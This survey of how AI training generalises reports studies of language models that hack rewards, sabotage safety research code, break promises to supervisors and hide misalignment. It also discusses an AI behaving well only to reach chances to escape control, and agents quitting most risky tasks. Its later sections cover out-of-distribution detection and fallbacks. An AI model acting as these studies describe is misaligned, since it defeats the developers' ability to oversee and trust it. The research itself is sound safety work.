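Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which contains both good and bad behaviour. They then train it further to behave as they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers replace part of the human judgement with a model that checks answers against written principles. For programming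 and mathematics, an automatic check can supply the score, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly. Whatever scores the answers is called the grader.

This training covers only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and standard safety training has relied heavily on conversations in which a user makes a request and the model answers or refuses. Language models now also work as agents that edit files, run programs and send messages over many steps. In a conversation, a model that has learned to avoid writing harmful replies behaves much like one that has learned to avoid causing harm. As an agent, the first model could delete a company's records without writing anything objectionable. Similarly, if somebody could check the model's honesty in every training example, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned to be honest or to be honest only when somebody can check.

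#### Chat training that did not reach agent tasks

Anthropic tested such a case in November 2025. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task:

1. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat in programming tasks.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which cheating was possible, and it learned to cheat.
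3. They tested it in unrelated situations. It had become more willing to cooperate with malicious users, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials.
4. They gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts and tested it again.

After the safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. Approving an X-ray model after testing it only on held-out images from the hospital that supplied its training data is the same mistake, but here it could give a misbehaving agent access to a company's code.

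More varied safety training fixed much of the problem, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also largely removed the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat.

The experiment shows that the same model can behave well in conversation and badly in agent tasks. It does not measure how often ordinary training has this result, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it.

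#### Narrow training with broad effects

The sabotage was a surprise because the training had rewarded only cheating at programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues had reported a similar effect earlier that year in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers.

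In a control experiment, the only change was that the user in each example asked for the insecure code to use in a security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile elsewhere, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. One explanation is that the original examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users", and training strengthened both. Anthropic's third remedy may work for the same reason, since permission to cheat makes cheating weaker evidence of bad intent.

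Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies of this kind can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until a particular context triggers it.

Generalisation can therefore be too narrow or too wide, and developers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. The chat training largely failed to carry over to agent tasks, as it should have, and the training on insecure code changed behaviour that had nothing to do with code. The second result is the bigger problem for anyone who adapts a general model to a special purpose. A plant operator who fine-tunes a model on its own maintenance records would have to retest behaviour unrelated to those records, as well as test whether the model had learned about maintenance.

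### Models that aim at the grader

Producing whatever the grader will score highly is a goal that fits almost all reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

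The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two goals as follows:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, about what different parties prefer.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers A and the developer's leadership prefers B.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
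4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The opposing preferences also matter because, in early experiments with one party at a time, a model that learned about one party's taste tended to infer that other parties shared it, so the researchers could not tell which party it was serving.

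They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise is the way to complete the work. The table shows the share of about 300 trials in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
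|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the documents about honesty, the documents about finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. A separate test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The documents about honesty made it break its promise much less often. This improvement is still a concern, because promise-keeping that depends on an expected reward from a grader may not continue when there is no grader, or when the grader cannot tell whether the promise was kept.

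Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They averaged the results over 14 kinds of task for each of four versions of o3, from early to late in the run. o3 sided with the grader more often as the run went on, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main kinds of task, and the results were mixed in the other two.

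Reward hacking strengthened the tendency. On one style choice, OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. None of the documents mentioned cheating, which suggests that these models had learned something more general than a few ways to cheat.

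#### How far the result extends

The rise in reward-seeking during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and its negative result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own method extensively before it worked reliably. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

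Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from other developers. A monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The contrasting documents are stronger evidence because they changed what the models did, whereas a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

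### Good behaviour that carries over

Developers have also trained models to behave well in some situations and found that the good behaviour carried over to others. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught o3 to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across 26 sets of test situations outside the training distribution, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

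This is a large improvement in situations the training had not covered. Failures still occurred in about one in 250 attempts in tests designed to provoke them, and an agent in wide use may make many thousands of decisions a day. Højmark and colleagues also report that this kind of training carried over significantly less well when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

OpenAI has since tried to train good character more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. The model improved on several safety benchmarks, but OpenAI did not publish details of the scenarios, so outsiders could not judge how much the benchmarks differed from the training.

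Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, attempted a replication with open models and published their data. They trained for only 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in all. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, improved on the same traits in subject areas left out of training. It also did better on separate safety benchmarks and was more robust when prompts told it to play a harmful character.

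The same training had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial scenarios were not good enough to teach these models much, or that the models had less room to improve. Either explanation would make the method less useful for the most capable systems, where developers need it most. Still, the positive result shows that broad effects from narrow training are not always harmful. The mechanism by which training on insecure code worsens a model's answers to unrelated questions may also allow training in honesty to improve them.

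### The case for more varied training

Developers can broaden safety training by adding new kinds of decision, such as whether an agent should accept a shutdown, or by presenting familiar decisions in new settings. A model trained to refuse to falsify reports in a bank, a laboratory and a shipyard is less likely to learn a rule that applies only to banks. This may take little extra work, because a small share of varied examples can have a large effect, as the randomly placed coins did. Varied training also helped in Anthropic's experiment, where chat training alone had failed.

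One practical objection is that nobody has a full list of the ways in which one text, or one moral choice, can differ from another. In CoinRun, the developers could vary the position of the coin because they knew that position was the problem. Developers of language models may produce a million scenarios that differ in names and settings but leave out the difference that matters. Another objection is that safety training can conflict with the rest of a model's training. If most of the training rewards winning by any means and a small part rewards restraint, a capable model may not show restraint in a new situation where the two conflict.

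#### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that adding scenarios cannot lower the reward of a model that correctly predicts the grader, because the grader sets the reward. Such a reward-seeking model scores as well as an honest one when the grader is right, and better when the grader makes a mistake. By contrast, adding levels with the coin elsewhere worked because it lowered the reward of agents that only ran to the right.

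More variety could even make matters worse. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose developers spread a fixed number of practice attempts, B, evenly over N kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets B/N attempts. A strategy that works on every kind also benefits from practice on the others, although each of those attempts is worth only a fraction c as much. Its effective practice on any one kind is

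(B/N) · (1 + (N − 1) · c)

which is 1 + (N − 1) · c times as much as the trick gets. If c is 0.1, the general strategy gets 1.9 times as much practice with 10 kinds of task and about 101 times as much with 1,000. Pleasing the grader is a strategy that works on every kind.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a more detailed mathematical model, in which reward-seeking and task-specific skills improve at different speeds and carry over from one task to another. If reward-seeking starts with some advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills, training on a wide enough variety of tasks makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it was very rare at first. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a model that is reasoning about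 the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the method against several training set-ups. Others could use such measurements to test the hypothesis about variety.

Even if the hypothesis is right, varied training is not necessarily bad for safety. "Do what the user intends" also works across environments, and so does arithmetic, as one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out. Variety would favour all general strategies over narrow tricks, but it would not favour one general strategy over another. Which one a model learns may depend on how often the grader is wrong. In CoinRun, a difference of at most 2% in reward was enough to change the agent's goal. If language models are anywhere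 near as sensitive, a grader that wrongly rewards 2% of cases could be enough to make a model pursue the grade instead of the task. Grading would then have to improve before training becomes more varied, or at least at the same time.

### Situations that nobody can safely test

Even with perfect grading, developers could never include some situations in training or tests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as the central difficulty in *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, a series of essays about advanced AI. Carlsmith calls a situation dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance to escape human control. Developers want to know that the system would not take that chance, but they can't find out by offering it, because they may not get a second attempt if the system takes it. They have to train and test the system in safe situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over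 to the first dangerous one, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

The earlier calculations about test length assumed that testers could survive a failure. If even one failure would be unacceptable, developers cannot run a single real trial. Reactor engineers cannot trigger a meltdown as a test either, but they can calculate its course from known physics. No comparable equations exist for a language model's choices. Developers can give a model a staged opportunity to cause the failure, but this is only a partial substitute because models may recognise tests and behave differently.

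Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. People trust close friends not to kill them, even though they have never tested this, and engineers landed people on the Moon without being able to practise the whole landing first. An AI system also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one that anyone could imagine. And not every flaw leads to catastrophe, since a system that sometimes cheats at its work will not necessarily try to seize power when it can.

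Several things make AI harder than these comparisons suggest. Developers may be unable to tell whether complicated behaviour is good even in a safe situation, and they may reward cheating they have not noticed. They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away. They also cannot set up some safe situations, such as tasks that last many months or the world after a major invention. A system's internal workings are mostly opaque. The system might also behave well in safe situations in order to reach dangerous ones, in which case its good record would be no evidence that it will behave well in the dangerous ones.

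The last possibility matters most for what testing can achieve. If developers can rule it out, the jump from safe to dangerous situations becomes an ordinary generalisation problem, and they can study smaller jumps. They could train a model where the stakes are low and test it where they are higher but still tolerable, or train it in conversation and test it as an agent, as Anthropic did. Carlsmith expects such experiments to be powerful because researchers can test an AI system in far more situations than they could a person, and can repeat each one with a single detail changed.

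If a system behaved safely the first time it had the option to cause harm, that would be meaningful evidence for the method that produced it, but not proof that the method will keep working. Each more capable system has new options, so its developers face the same uncertainty again. They also have fewer safe ways to test it, because a more capable system might manipulate a tester in conversation or break out of an ordinary computer network.

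## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back

Developers who cannot test a dangerous situation in advance can still try to build a system that stops relying on its model when the situation is unfamiliar. Plaut bases a research programme on this plan, which has three steps while the system is running:

1. Calculate a score, s(x), for how unfamiliar the current input x is.
2. Compare the score with a threshold, t, that the developers chose beforehand.
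3. If the score is below t, act on the model's output. Otherwise use a fallback, which is a safe action such as stopping or handing over to a person.

The plan can work in a new kind of accident even if the model would not produce the right response, as long as the unfamiliarity score is high early enough for the fallback to take effect.

### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score uses the model's own output. A classifier calculates a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities:

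pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)  and  s(x) = 1 − (highest pₖ)

The score is 0.02 if the model gives "cyclist" a probability of 98%, and 0.6 if its highest probability is 40%. It takes very little computation, but it only compares the known classes with one another. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 67%. If a more unusual input triples these logits to 6, 3 and 0, the highest probability rises to 95%, so the input looks more familiar.

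The probabilities can be useful even if they are inaccurate. If a model reported 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, a threshold of 85% would separate them perfectly. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. For models trained for chat, the probabilities did not match how often the answers were right, but they helped predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models.

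Another score measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of M models that developers train separately on the same task. If f̄(x) is their average output, the disagreement is

s(x) = (1/M) · Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

The two coolant-leak models that differed only in their starting weights show how this works. Both output 1 for an ordinary leak, so the score is 0. For the ruptured steam generator tube they output 0.8 and −0.8, so the score is 0.64. But they disagree only because they happened to learn different rules. When the humidity signal was stronger, training favoured humidity, so models that started with weights near zero would agree with one another and all miss the ruptured tube.

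Developers can also measure the distance from the training data. The severe-accident screen applied the Mahalanobis distance to predicted instrument readings. For images, developers usually apply it to the network's features, φ(x), which are the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output layer. They calculate the average features μₖ of each class and a shared matrix Σ that describes how the features vary, and then take the distance to the nearest class:

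s(x) = minₖ √((φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ))

Suppose a single feature averages 10 for cars and 20 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An object at 21 scores 0.5. An object at 40 scores 10, although a classifier might classify it as a lorry with great confidence.

No score for detecting unfamiliar situations is best everywhere. In the York survey, Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several scores for image models in which using the model's highest output probability as the score worked best overall, but not on every dataset.

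### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more needless handovers. In an invented example, a system meets a million situations, and its model would fail dangerously in 100 of them. The detector's scores for ordinary situations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for dangerous situations follow the same curve shifted to an average of 2. The detector is fairly good, with an AUC of 0.92.

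| Threshold | Needless handovers | Failures missed | Handovers that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159,000 | 16 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 50 | 1 in 460 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 84 | 1 in 86 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a needless handover. Of the three thresholds, 2 does the least total harm if a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad, and 1 does the least if it is 10,000 times as bad. But operators who take control 1,900 times for each real danger may stop taking the alerts seriously, so the lowest threshold could lead to more missed failures in practice than the table shows.

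Developers can rarely measure how many failures a detector will miss, because they have no examples of accidents that nobody has foreseen. They can set the detector's threshold so that, for instance, 2% of familiar cases exceed it, which controls the number of needless handovers but leaves the number of missed failures unknown. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a specification state both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. However, testers can measure a detection rate only on the unfamiliar cases they have collected, and Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector may do well on these and poorly on others.

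### Dangerous inputs that look familiar

The score depends only on the input. If a ruptured tube produces exactly the same readings as a familiar leak, it gets the same score, and no threshold can separate the two. But the first snow of winter may raise the score of every image from a car's camera, even on roads where the car should drive as usual. The plan is therefore weakest against structural differences that leave the input looking familiar, and surface differences can trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

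Making a detector more sensitive to small differences in meaning tends to make it more sensitive to noise and weather too. Hodge and colleagues also describe a "feature gap", in which two objects with very different meanings have similar textures or shapes. They stress that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. For example, a blurred road sign and an entirely new kind of sign are both unfamiliar, but the car may need to handle them differently.

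A score based on the model's own features has a further weakness, because training does little to preserve information that does not help with the model's task. If a leak detector relies on humidity and ignores pressure, its features may barely change when pressure falls. A separate anomaly detector that receives the raw readings would flag the ruptured tube, since pressure never fell in training without a rise in humidity. This is easy with two readings, but in a photograph with a million pixels, the few that matter may have little effect on the anomaly detector's score.

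Models trained on broad data can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a test in which CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet, identified with over 90% accuracy unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar classes. CLIP needed the names of the unfamiliar classes, so this method suits hazards that people can list in advance.

### Theoretical limits

A better detector might solve some of these problems, but mathematics sets limits on what any detector can learn from familiar cases alone. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), worked out some of these limits. In a simplified version of their set-up, R_in is the share of familiar cases that a detector wrongly flags, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar cases that it wrongly accepts. If a share α of the cases in use are unfamiliar, the overall error is

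R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

Detection is learnable if, as familiar training data grows, an algorithm's error approaches the lowest error any available detector could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and for every α.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn a near-optimal detector for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The difficulty arises when the two overlap. Suppose leaks are familiar, ruptured tubes are not, and both give identical readings. If a share α of the cases are ruptures, a detector that accepts these readings is wrong in a share α of cases, and one that flags them is wrong in a share 1 − α. Accepting is better if 1% of the cases are ruptures, and flagging is better if 99% are. The training data provide no information about α because they contain no ruptures, so the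 algorithm has to return the same detector in both situations, and that detector will be far from the best in at least one.

Detection can be unlearnable even without the overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps that could contain either unfamiliar cases or familiar ones that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues showed that this happens under fairly mild conditions on the available detectors, such as a limit on their complexity. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for that to be very reassuring.

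*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUC. Because AUC does not depend on a threshold, choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

These theorems rule out a guarantee for all cases, but a detector can still work well in many. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the impossibility results and then looked for realistic conditions under which it does not apply. One such condition is a minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training case will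 then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough data it will reject few familiar ones.

The amount of data needed can be very large. Ten instrument readings, each divided into ten intervals, have ten billion combinations, although the data would have to cover far fewer because real readings vary together. The harder problem is the assumption that accidents nobody has seen will lie at least a minimum distance from the training data. A ruptured tube violates this assumption when its readings resemble those of an ordinary leak.

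### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin, is a useful test because the change that matters is small but visible. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help in 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place. Whenever it asked, a second agent that had trained on levels of this kind chose the next action for it.

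The researchers set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from ordinary training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its highest action probability was as low as the lowest 20% in training, so it would ask on 20% of steps in ordinary levels. It asked at almost the same rate in the changed levels, which suggests that moving the coin had little effect on its overall confidence.

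Asking for help always improved the results. But asking at random steps worked significantly better than using any of the five scores based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask, and about as well as using the best detector, Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD is a one-class method that learns to map familiar cases close to a central point and scores each new case by its distance from that point. The agent that used its action probabilities asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

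Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two programs on the changed levels to decide when to ask, which developers could not do for an unforeseen accident. Both programs did far better than every other method. The one that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked less often with a coin (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's features probably did not represent the coin. If so, no method that relied on those features could have detected that the coin had moved.

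Czempin and colleagues (2026) changed the setup so that once the agent asks, a mentor controls the rest of the level. According to Plaut, who took part in both studies, two simple rules did best. One was to ask when the highest action probability fell below a threshold, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability q at every step. Ensemble disagreement and Deep SVDD did not beat a random decision at the start of each level.

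The studies partly disagree, since the highest-probability rule did worse than random asking in 2024 but was among the best in 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from what "random" means. Asking at random steps was the baseline in the earlier study and one of the two winning rules in the later one. Handing the rest of the level to the mentor may also have helped the highest-probability rule, because a mentor who is asked late, at the wall, then has time to go back for the coin.

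Asking at random steps works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer. The probability that it has asked by step n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, this is about 40% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. Plaut points out that such a rule succeeds only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, most of these requests would come too late. Plaut also calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

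### Language-model agents that can quit

A language-model agent can describe a risk in words, so developers can tell it when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks using simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out important details. In one task, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

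Each model attempted the tasks under three different prompts. The ordinary prompt did not mention quitting, a second added that the agent could quit at any time, and a third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

The option to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models:

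| Model | Tasks quit with explicit instructions | Safety, ordinary prompt → explicit instructions | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt → explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the average combines models that quit with models that did not. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The other six gained much less safety and became slightly more helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost no helpfulness even though it abandoned nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Its helpfulness was low to begin with, so it probably quit many tasks that it would otherwise have done badly.

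The study does not show how often the agents would quit needlessly, because the researchers designed every task to contain a risk. An assistant that abandoned 72% of ordinary office tasks would be of little use. Plaut, a co-author, adds that they did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the general warning may have caused some of the improvement. The method also depends on a cooperative agent, and Plaut concedes that one with a harmful goal would probably avoid asking for help.

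### Monitors around the model

Engineers can place checks around a model as well as inside it. Adelard, in its report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the permitted conditions | Conditions such as adequate lighting are hard to define and check automatically |
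| Health | The model's internal state or confidence | The check usually depends on the model it is checking |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within fixed limits | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using the model |

The monitors are meant to keep the system inside both a safe region, where it causes no harm, and an effective region, where its developers have shown that it works. If a disturbance takes the system outside either region, a monitor should intervene. But the system may still fail in small parts of the effective region that testing missed.

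Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. It recommends making the model itself more robust and examining what would happen if an unfamiliar input went undetected. It also warns engineers not to treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

Behaviour monitors have the advantage that they can work without detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. A boundary that keeps a robot out of a room applies even if the robot's camera has misread the scene. Fixed limits can fail too, if an accident requires an action outside them. For example, a cap on coolant flow that protects a pump in normal operation could leave a reactor core short of coolant during a large leak.

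Engineers can also check some outputs before anyone acts on them. They can run a proposed sequence of actions on a simulated copy of the plant and reject it if the result is unsafe. This check suits planning better than emergencies, and the simulation has to represent the actual accident.

Hodge and colleagues recommend using detection throughout a system's life. Engineers should decide in the specification what the system will do after an alert, because a fallback affects the whole design. While collecting data, they can use detectors to find gaps and mislabelled examples. During testing, a cluster of high detector scores may reveal a part of the operational domain that the model has not learned. Once the system is in use, monitors need to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. After a lasting change,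 engineers may need to retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe.

### When the fallback is dangerous or too late

Stopping is a good fallback for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new hazard. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco did so while pulling over, which is a standard fallback. The fallback therefore has to suit the accident, which the system may have misidentified.

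Handing over to a person is often the only alternative because, as Adelard notes, a conventional program is unlikely to be able to do the model's job. But people need time to understand what is happening. If a car travels at speed v, can brake at a rate a and detects an obstacle at distance d, the time left before braking must begin is

(d − v²/2a) / v

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking within about 1.9 seconds to avoid hitting an obstacle 120 metres ahead. If the car waited for a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, it would hit the obstacle before the driver could respond. The car therefore has to start braking by itself, even if a person decides what to do next. Plaut similarly recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives.

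Help may also be scarce when it is most needed. If 100 driverless cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, they create 200 minutes of work per hour, enough to require at least four assistants. But if a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a city, all 100 cars might ask within the same minute. Even a prompt answer can be wrong, as when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

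Where no person can help, a system has to learn for itself how far to trust its model. Plaut describes a mathematical analysis by Liaw and Plaut (2026) in which a system chooses between its usual policy and a fallback that is always safe but earns nothing. It assumes that the reward r from the usual policy changes by at most L for each unit of distance from familiar conditions:

r(distance) ≥ r(0) − L · distance

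If the reward is 1 in familiar conditions and falls by at most L = 0.5 per unit of distance from them, the usual policy cannot do harm within a distance of 2. A little further out, any possible loss is small, so the system can risk exploring there, but it always falls back in very unfamiliar conditions. Under this and some other assumptions, the system's average performance approaches the best possible over time. The guarantee fails if a tiny change in the readings can separate a harmless leak from a disaster, because L would then have to be very large and the safe distance would shrink to almost zero.

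## Broader training and narrower use

A fallback limits harm when a system meets a situation its model can't handle. Developers can also make such situations rarer, either by training the model to handle more of them or by restricting the system to conditions in which they have shown it works. Ullrich and colleagues describe the same choice for when tests reveal a false assumption, and say the right option depends on the application.

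### Adding accidents to the training data

#### Simulated and generated accidents

Simulation lets developers train a model on collisions and equipment failures without endangering anyone. The training can include any accident whose causes the simulator can reproduce, provided someone sets it up.

Companies including Waymo and Wayve have also built generative models, which learn from recorded drives to produce artificial sensor recordings. Such a model can show a familiar street in snow, or put an animal on a road where no test car encountered one. But the model is itself learned from data, so if its training recordings contained few overturning lorries, it may generate lorries that overturn unrealistically.

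More training in a simulator does not correct the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulator gives every road enough grip for a car to brake at 7 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s then stops in 29 metres, so a model that starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle never hits one in training. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at more than 45 km/h. Varying the grip in training would fix this, but the developers would first have to realise that the grip is wrong.

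Evidence is mixed on whether gains in simulation carry over to the real world. The roadside detector that learned partly from game images failed in a real car. The racing drone Swift learned to fly in a simulator and beat human champions, but its developers had first corrected the simulator with data from real flights on the same track. Developers of self-driving cars can collect such data for hard braking on a test track, but not for most serious accidents. Neither example shows how many road accidents simulated training prevents. Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to the real world in stages and improving both the simulator and the system at each stage.

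#### Searching for failures

Engineers tend to simulate the accidents they already have in mind. A search program can look for others by using each result to choose the next test. Suppose another car cuts in ahead, and the system avoids a collision only if the gap is larger than some unknown distance between 0 and 64 metres. Testing every whole metre takes 64 runs, but a program that tests the middle of the remaining range each time finds the threshold to within a metre in six. With ten such parameters, a complete grid would take more than a billion billion runs, so testers have to search selectively.

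This shortcut assumes that a larger gap is always safer. If the system also fails when the gap is between 48 and 52 metres, the program may never test that range. A search can find dangerous combinations that nobody foresaw, but it can miss others, and it can combine only the parameters included in the simulator.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a way to check a model between its training cases. For two neighbouring cases x₁ and x₂, engineers calculate how far the model's output departs from a straight line between its outputs for the two cases:

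largest departure = max over α from 0 to 1 of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂))|

For example, a model might predict fuel temperatures of 640 °C when coolant flow is at 50% and 600 °C when it is at 60%. A straight line between these points gives 620 °C at 55%. A prediction of 623 °C there would be unremarkable, but 560 °C would suggest that the developers need more data.

The check addresses Adelard's concern that a model that succeeds on two similar inputs may still fail on inputs between them. However, Dietterich warns that the available methods for calculating the maximum may not work for large networks. The straight line can also be wrong, for example if a valve opens at 55% flow and the real temperature drops suddenly. The check also provides no information about accidents outside the range of the training data.

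#### Continuous sampling

Some situations contain things that nobody thought to put in a simulator. To find these, Condurache recommends that developers of systems for varied environments, such as roads, keep collecting data throughout the system's life:

1. A fleet of vehicles records data and sends back cases in which the model seems to perform poorly.
2. Developers label these cases, check the labels and divide the cases between training and testing.
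3. They retrain the model and verify it. If they need examples of something extremely rare, they add simulated ones.
4. They install the new model in the fleet, which continues to collect data.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call their version of this cycle a data flywheel.

Choosing which cases to send back is the difficult step, because the car has no correct answers to check its output against. Condurache suggests comparing the system's decisions with those of a human driver, and its detections with a detailed map. If the driver brakes for something that the model missed, the recording is worth examining. But this comparison requires a human driver, so a driverless fleet needs another way to find its mistakes.

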